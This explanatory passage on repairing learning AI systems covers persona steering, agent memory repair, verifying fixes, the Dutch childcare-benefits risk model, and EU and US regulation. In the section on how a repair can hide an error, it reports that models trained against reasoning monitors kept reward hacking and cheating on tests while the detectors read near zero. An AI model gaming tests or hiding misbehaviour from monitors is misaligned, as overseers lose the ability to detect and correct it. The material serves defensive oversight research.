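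Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on answers with an "evil" persona. The model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with the vector. With milder examples, the scores were 34.3 and 1.3. The method also reduced a trait the model already had. When the team continued training a strongly evil model on similar data, its score was 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

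At this strength, the vector supplied more of the trait than was needed to fit the examples, so training pushed the weights away from the trait. When the researchers removed that part of the training signal, the protection weakened but did not disappear, so this push explains only part of the protection.

The method can also stop a model from learning things it should learn. When the evil answers were all in capital letters, ordinary training led the model to use capitals 99.4% of the time, but training with the vector reduced this to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of both the evil and the capitals. The vector for hallucination (inventing facts) lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

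Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, had more success with hallucination in a different test. They taught the same model 1,000 recent facts, which also made it hallucinate more. When they steered strongly enough to return hallucination to its original level, the model correctly answered 79% of questions about the new facts if they steered during training, but only 37% if they steered during use. Without steering, it answered 93% correctly. Steering during training therefore seems better for a system that has to keep learning, provided the operator knows in advance which trait to prevent.

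Preventative steering can still change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used vectors for hallucination and flattery on three models and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. With the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B in one test fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score stayed above 77%. The flattery vector, however, raised the success rate against a Llama model from 8.2% to 11.9%, although another safety test of the same model showed a slight improvement. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of these cases, so an operator who measured only those would have missed the changes in safety. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

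### Memory entries and generated code

Deleting a bad memory entry may not remove the error, even when a person can read the entry. By the time the operator finds the refund agent's misleading entries, the agent may have summarized them, turned the summary into advice for itself and written a tool that follows the advice. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) notes that some memory systems keep the same information as raw conversation, extracted facts and compressed notes, so deleting one copy leaves the others. In tests reported in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that deleting the memory record did not reduce leaks of the deleted information. Telling the agent to forget also failed once the researchers probed for the information.

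The operator therefore needs a record of *provenance*, which shows what the system used to make each item. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record to repair memory and generated tools. Its program first withdraws the bad entry and everything derived from it, directly or indirectly. It then rebuilds what it can from sound material and returns each item to use only after the item passes a set of checks. In six existing memory systems, 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items remained in use after someone deleted or corrected their source, or replaced a tool or interface it depended on. With complete provenance, the program left none in use, which follows from its design.

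Removal can miss many affected items even when only a few links are missing from the record. When the researchers deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did. Errors can pass through many items, and one missing link can hide every item after it. If an item depends on the bad entry through a chain of 20 links and 1% of links are missing, the chance that the chain is broken is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

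Checking only the format of items before reuse would have let through 88.6% of the faulty ones, and checking only task performance would have let through 29.8%. Correcting an entry preserves more than deleting it, since a correction provides new material to rebuild from. On one set of tasks, the program returned to use 45.1% of the items it considered repairable when entries were corrected, but only 22.4% when they were deleted.

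If a system has trained on its own experience, its memory and weights need separate repairs. In a test with one such model, Zhao and colleagues found that 83.4% of later actions still relied on outdated information when only the weights were repaired. Repairing only the memory reduced this to zero but had almost no effect on what the weights had learned. Combining the repairs addressed both the outdated actions and the errors in the weights.

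Deleted information can also come back. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests whether agents reconstruct it from what they had derived from it and write it back into memory. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes a permanent list of deleted entries that the memory system checks at every retrieval. The list may not stop an agent from fetching the same faulty code from the internet, so the operator may also have to block the source.

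### How a repair can hide an error

An operator can try to repair a system by training it until a detector stops flagging an error, but this training rewards any change that lowers the detector's score, even if the error remains.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on training models that engaged in reward hacking. During training, a second model read their written reasoning and penalized signs of cheating. They found that this could suppress the signs faster than the cheating itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues more generally that training a model to write acceptable reasoning may make the text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

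Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a model on programming problems that it could appear to solve by passing one visible test. They penalized the model using one of three detectors, each of which had beforehand told honest from dishonest solutions better than chance. With two of the detectors, all six training runs ended with a median score of zero, but the share of solutions that cheated ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. Runs with the same detector differed only in their random seeds. An operator looking at the detector's score could not have told the better runs from the worst.

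The third detector, a probe, failed because the training program applied it at a different point in the text from the one where it had worked. Its score was close to zero from the first recorded step. In all three runs, more than 95% of solutions involved cheating. An operator should therefore check that a detector still responds to known cases of the fault in the exact setting where it will be used.

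Switching to a different detector does not reliably remove a learned error. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that a penalty from a monitor delayed reward hacking but did not remove the incentive for it, and that using another model as the monitor did not change this. Reward hacking stayed lower when the researchers added rewards meant to keep the written reasoning informative to a monitor. But the incentive to cheat came from a flawed measure of success, so an operator should repair that measure first. If the refund agent learns from customers' ratings, the operator should stop rewarding ratings that customers gave because they received a refund. Otherwise the agent still has an incentive to return to the old behaviour.

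Trying twenty repairs and keeping the one with the lowest detector score has the same effect, though milder, so at least one good test should play no part in making or choosing the repair.

### Verifying a repair

Before the repair, the operator saves a copy of the faulty version and sets aside tests that the people or programs making the repair will not see. Each test should reveal the error in the faulty copy, since a test that this copy already passes cannot show improvement. The tests should also check for the error in different ways. Doshi and Stickland found that simple rewording, or a few examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), removed knowledge is often easier to recover through questions that require several steps of reasoning than through direct ones. To test for the asthma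 rule, the hospital could compare the system's outputs for pairs of patients who differ only in asthma, then for pairs in which only wheezing or medication suggests it.

If the repaired version passes, the operator examines its internals, where access allows. The operator can fit a new probe to test whether the activations still contain the feature behind the error, and change the feature to test whether it still affects the output. The asthma feature can remain, because a good model needs to recognize asthma, but the feature should no longer lower the predicted risk.

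*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examined twelve unlearning methods by measuring how sensitive a model's predictions on different texts were to each weight. Methods with similar scores for forgetting could change this sensitivity by very different amounts. On one model, two methods changed it by only 0.03% for the material to be forgotten, so they had hardly altered how the weights handled that material. Such a result is a good reason to run a harder test, though it does not prove that the knowledge is still there.

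A harder test is to try to make the error return. Suppose a customer-service model learned through retraining to offer unrequested refunds, and the operator has repaired it. The operator briefly trains a separate copy on old conversations in which the model gave such refunds for electronics, then tests it on furniture. A version from before the error gets the same training and test as a control, and neither copy should ever go into use. If the repaired copy offers unrequested refunds to 40% of furniture customers and the control to 5%, the repair probably only hid the error. The control is essential because even a model that never had the error can learn the rule from electronics and apply it to furniture, whereas learning some dates doesn't teach a model other, unrelated dates. If the error doesn't return, the evidence for removal is stronger, though longer training might still bring it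 back.

The operator also checks whether the repair has caused new damage, especially to material related to what was removed. Ataee and Triantafillou compare the target material with related material that should stay and with general text. With one widely used unlearning method, the internal change was 7.05% for the target, 6.04% for related material and 0.24% for general text. A test on general text alone would have missed nearly all of the side effects. For the pneumonia model, the related cases would include patients with other lung diseases. The operator can also count negative flips, which are cases that the faulty version got right and the repaired version gets wrong. The results of Tang and colleagues are a reason to run several safety tests instead of one.

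These checks describe the system only on the day of the test. If the next update uses the same records, customer ratings or public code, the system may learn the error again, and even harmless data may bring it back. The operator therefore adds the tests for the old error to those every future update has to pass, with some new cases each time so that the system cannot adapt to a fixed set. Where possible, the operator also builds the repair into the update itself. In the logistic regression for pneumonia, the hospital could keep the asthma weight at zero or above in every monthly refit, however many asthmatic patients had survived in intensive care.

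## Records, access and legal duties for systems that keep learning

A repair protects people only as long as later staff know about it, and people harmed by a learned error can seek redress only if somebody can find out which version of the system handled their case. Both depend on records. The Dutch tax authority used a self-updating model for more than six years without keeping enough of them.

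### The Dutch benefits model

The Netherlands pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office used a learned model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check before payment. According to the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, a letter the finance ministry sent to parliament in November 2021, the model gave every pending application a risk score between 0 and 1 each month. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. Meanwhile the applicants waited, sometimes for months, for a new benefit or an increase.

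Staff had built the model from past applications they had judged correct or incorrect, and they kept adding new examples. These included applications the model had selected, so its choices influenced what it learned next. Staff also added some applications chosen at random, which is the usual remedy for selective labels but does not help if the labels themselves are misleading.

The Ministerie van Financiën's December letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), acknowledges that staff applied the rules too strictly until October 2019. They could reject a whole application because a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of the required contribution. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to find errors. The model therefore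 learned to predict who would fail a strict paperwork check, and many of those people were entitled to at least some of the money.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study, covers a sample of 600 childcare cases that the model had selected. Staff asked 448 of these applicants for documents, and 221 sent nothing or not enough. Staff reminded only 71 of the 221 and went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit for the rest. The researchers had chosen the sample by outcome, so these proportions do not hold for all applicants.

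One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it in 2013, partly because of a recent fraud involving people from Bulgaria and because they had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. The indicator mattered less as the examples included more correct applications from applicants without Dutch nationality. Staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

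Retraining had weakened this learned rule, but another input gave the model similar information. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which indicates how long that person has lived in the Netherlands. The ministry did not point out this link with nationality until April 2022, more than two years after the office last used the model.

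### What officials could see, and how the fault came to light

The staff who checked an application saw neither its score nor the reason for its selection. Managers evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the financial results, but the Ministerie van Financiën later admitted that the office had not thought enough about the model's overall output. The office first examined this output properly in late 2019, when it analysed the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month. People with low incomes, single parents and people without Dutch nationality were all over-represented. This was partly because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

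A deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator as early as 2013. The investigation that established the facts began with a tip in April 2017, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority at first said it did not use nationality to select people for checks. Almost two years later, the director of the benefits office acknowledged that this answer had been wrong or incomplete.

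The regulator's investigators then visited the office, questioned staff and examined the systems. They obtained eight scorecards dated between March 2016 and April 2019, which list the indicators and the points for each, and these confirmed that the model had used nationality. The tax authority said the model had used it since 2013, but the regulator could not check this because nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016. The regulator concluded that using nationality was discriminatory and that a less intrusive method had been available, so an indicator can be unlawful even if it improves a model's predictions.

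When parliament asked how heavily each indicator had counted over the years, the Dutch Ministry of Finance replied that it could not say. There was no single number for each, because the weights had kept changing and the indicators affected one another. But with a saved copy of each version of the model and the applications it scored, staff could have changed only the nationality field in an application and compared the two scores to see whether nationality mattered. For 2014, officials later found the lists of selected cases but could no longer retrieve the indicator scores.

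The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for complaints and objections. It formally abandoned the model in July 2020 because the privacy risks were not properly documented, and finished the missing assessment in March 2021. By then the cabinet had resigned over the wider childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The regulator fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for unlawful data processing (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In July 2024, Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported that the regulator thought very little had changed across government since then.

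It is uncertain how much of the harm the model caused. It helped decide who faced a harsh check, but the harshness came from the rules and the people applying them. The model selected nearly 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. About 5,500 of the people selected are also officially recognized victims of the scandal. The 2024 study compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 that the office had selected in other ways and found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly. However, the comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, and the study did not examine whether the model had selected the right people.

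Amnesty International called for a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that have legal effects or a major impact on people. A ban would have made the model easier to examine, but it would not have prevented the main fault, because people chose the nationality indicator before the model was in use. A version frozen in 2013 would have kept giving nationality its original weight, while the retrained model gradually stopped using it.

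### The records and powers that oversight needs

An operator needs a log with one entry for each update. Each entry should record the old and new versions, the data or experience behind the change, the test results, who approved it, and when it took effect. It should also record which training examples the system had selected or influenced. If an agent edits its memory hundreds of times a day, nobody can approve each edit, so the log should record the rule that allowed the edit and the person responsible for that rule. The system must not be able to alter the log.

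The operator also has to decide in advance how long to keep these records. During the Dutch investigation, the regulator could not establish how often the office had run database searches by nationality, because an employee had deleted them, citing privacy rules.

Saved versions let people rerun an old decision. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Saving a copy every night for a year takes about five terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. For a model a hundred times larger, the operator might keep a few complete copies and store only the changes in between. As with a rollback, each saved version also needs its memory, instructions and tools.

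Some outcome records have to be independent of the system's decisions. The benefits office could have drawn 1,000 applications at random each year and given them to reviewers who did not know the scores and had no recovery target. If 5% contained real errors, the office could have estimated that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. A group that makes up a tenth of applicants would have contributed only about 100 cases and five errors, which is too few for a useful comparison, so the office would have needed to draw extra cases from that group.

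Auditors need access that does not depend on the operator's answers. The Dutch regulator received a false answer by letter and made progress once it could examine documents and systems on site. As an earlier section explained, auditors can learn very different amounts from inputs and outputs, internals or training data, so an access right should specify which of these it covers.

Someone must be able to stop the learning without stopping the service, because families still need their benefits while engineers look for an error. The operator should therefore be able to freeze the weights, memory and instructions and continue with a tested version. The person with this power should not have targets that depend on the system staying in use, and needs a way to stop the system completely if no safe version exists.

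Finally, affected people need to know that a system played a part in their case, the main reasons for the decision and how to object. Dutch parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often received no answer. Of the nearly 93,000 selected applications, about 4% led to a formal objection. People who do not know the reason for a decision have little basis for objecting to it, so an operator could easily mistake such a low rate for evidence that the decisions were right. If the operator later finds an error, it should use its log to identify and inform everyone whose case the faulty versions handled.

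### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has specific rules for systems that keep learning. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used for credit scoring and public benefits. The Act calls the developer the *provider* and the organization that uses the system the *deployer*. An operator that builds its own system, or substantially changes one it bought, can be both.

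These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For systems built into products, they start on August 2, 2028, according to another law firm, VdA.

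Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems must automatically record events throughout their life, including events that help to identify risks or substantial changes. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for a lender that waits a year to learn whether a borrower repays. Providers must also keep technical documentation, which must describe relevant changes to the system, available for ten years. The Act does not expressly require a saved copy of every version.

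The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be aware that they may trust it too much. The Act does not separately require a way to freeze learning while the system keeps running.

Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The Act does not specify how providers should prove they have done this. A random sample of outcomes, or the exclusion of cases the system has influenced, would be reasonable evidence.

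A substantial change normally requires a new conformity assessment, which is the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to the system and its performance that result from learning don't count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them at the first assessment. Describing changes in advance is hard for an agent that writes its own tools, as it is when announcing possible updates to an auditor, because an assessor would learn very little from a plan broad enough to cover every possible tool.

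Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. The 2026 amendment kept this duty but dropped the plan for a binding monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must issue guidance with a template by September 2, 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes it easier to look for bias. Testing whether a system treats ethnic groups differently may require data on ethnicity, which privacy law usually protects from such use. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data for this purpose if no other data would work and they protect it and delete it afterwards. The article lists cases where outputs influence later inputs as a particular reason for doing so. Deployers do not have to use this permission.

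Outside access to a system's internals is limited. Regulators can obtain the documentation and the training and test data, and can request the source code if other checks are not enough. Independent assessment bodies can examine the trained model and its parameters as a last resort. But providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, including those for public benefits, so no independent body is involved. Under the amended Article 25, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one can ask the original provider for information about known failures and for targeted technical access. The original provider has no duty to comply if it has clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

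Until these rules apply, the EU's general data protection law is the main safeguard for personal data. The Dutch fine was based partly on this law, which also lets regulators inspect the equipment that processes such data. The law doesn't help much with errors that involve no personal data, such as an agent's faulty estimate of travel distances.

### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device in the United States normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed the manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without another review.

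In its guidance for AI devices, completed in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a change plan with three parts. The first is a description of the planned changes, such as retraining a program that detects strokes on brain scans so that it works with a new scanner. The second is a protocol that sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what score each version must reach. The third is an assessment of benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect one another. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

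This resembles the controlled release described earlier, with a regulator approving the procedure instead of each result. The plan can cover both automatic updates and those engineers make by hand. The protection it provides depends on the tests it requires. If a plan for the pneumonia models had required only a good score on new hospital records, every version with the asthma rule could have passed.

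The FDA's list of authorized AI devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, but it did not show which devices use change plans or continue to learn in use, so anyone who wanted a count had to read the summaries for individual devices. In 2019, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorized until then typically had "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time for the same input. The law on change plans does not give hospitals or patients a right to inspect a device's weights. The FDA mainly reviews the manufacturer's descriptions and test results, although it can also inspect manufacturers' premises and records.

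### Laws for frontier AI

Two state laws in the United States instead require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

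Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Six companies have made voluntary commitments under the White House accord of September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

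These measures would probably miss most of the errors described so far. California's law, for example, mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. This requirement would not normally cover a company whose rented model learns to give unrequested refunds.

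| Rules | When they apply | Does anyone get access to internals? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, in limited cases: source code for regulators, trained models for some assessors |
| EU data protection law | Since 2018 | Regulators can inspect systems that process personal data |
| US medical device plans | Since December 2022 | No specific right to examine weights |
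| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | A duty to have an audit does not by itself guarantee it |
| White House accord | Auditors by December 31, 2026 | A promise to hire auditors does not by itself guarantee it |

The last two depend a lot on what "audit" comes to mean. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own written procedures without testing a model. Such an audit might have found the missing privacy assessment in the Dutch case, but not the link between nationality and the age of a person's citizen number.

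### Who is responsible for what a system learns

Rules can assign duties, but some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly take the blame when a system learns something nobody foresaw. In the best-known version of this argument, Matthias (2004) holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if that person could know the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict the rules it will learn in use, so if such a rule causes harm, neither meets these conditions, however careful they were. Matthias did not think society would give up these machines, and concluded that it faces a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

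Matthias's argument is strongest for errors that were truly hidden. It applies poorly to the Dutch case, where people chose the nationality indicator, set the strict rules and neglected to examine the results. An ombudsman had warned them. Operators can use "the system learned it" as an excuse for not having looked, so anyone who relies on the argument should first have to show that reasonable checks would have missed the error.

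In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that Matthias's single gap is really four. The first is in *culpability*, or who deserves blame. The second is in *moral accountability*, people's ability to explain their actions to those they affect. The third is in *public accountability*, the duty of officials to explain themselves to a parliament or court, and the fourth is in *active responsibility*, the duty to look ahead and prevent harm. The Dutch caseworkers could not tell a parent why the model had selected an application, the ministry could not tell parliament how much nationality had counted, and for years nobody took on the job of examining the model's overall effect. Better records and clear duties could have closed the last three gaps, even if nobody deserved blame for a particular learned weight.

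Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems and organizations for *meaningful human control*, an idea that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in 2018. Such control has two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. *Tracing* requires that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. The refund agent fails the tracking condition because it responds to ratings, while its operator wants it to respond to whether a refund is due. It fails the tracing condition if the manager who approved its memory feature never understood that the agent would learn from ratings.

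Operators can satisfy the second condition on paper by naming a responsible person who has no real power. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. One example is a supervisor who has to approve 300 updates a day and cannot reject any without missing a deadline. The person responsible for updates therefore needs time to examine them and the authority to stop them.

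A third reply is that the decision to deploy is enough for liability. An operator may not be able to predict which wrong rules a system will learn, but can predict that it will probably learn some. People who keep dangerous animals often have to pay for the damage the animals do, even if the keeper could not have foreseen a particular attack. Those who profit from a learning system could similarly pay for its errors. This avoids Matthias's conditions, because compensation does not require blame. It also gives operators a financial reason to look for hidden errors. However, it could discourage operators from deploying useful systems, especially small operators who cannot insure themselves.

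The EU has adopted part of this approach for manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. When deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. They can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if it fails to do so. A manufacturer with no record of its updates could find that presumption hard to rebut.

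In most cases, manufacturers can still avoid liability for a hidden error if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover it. Better detection methods therefore make this defence harder to use.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help a borrower wrongly refused a loan or a parent whose benefits were wrongly stopped. The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, regardless of how the office had selected them. As of December 2024, it had not decided whether to compensate people for being selected by the model.
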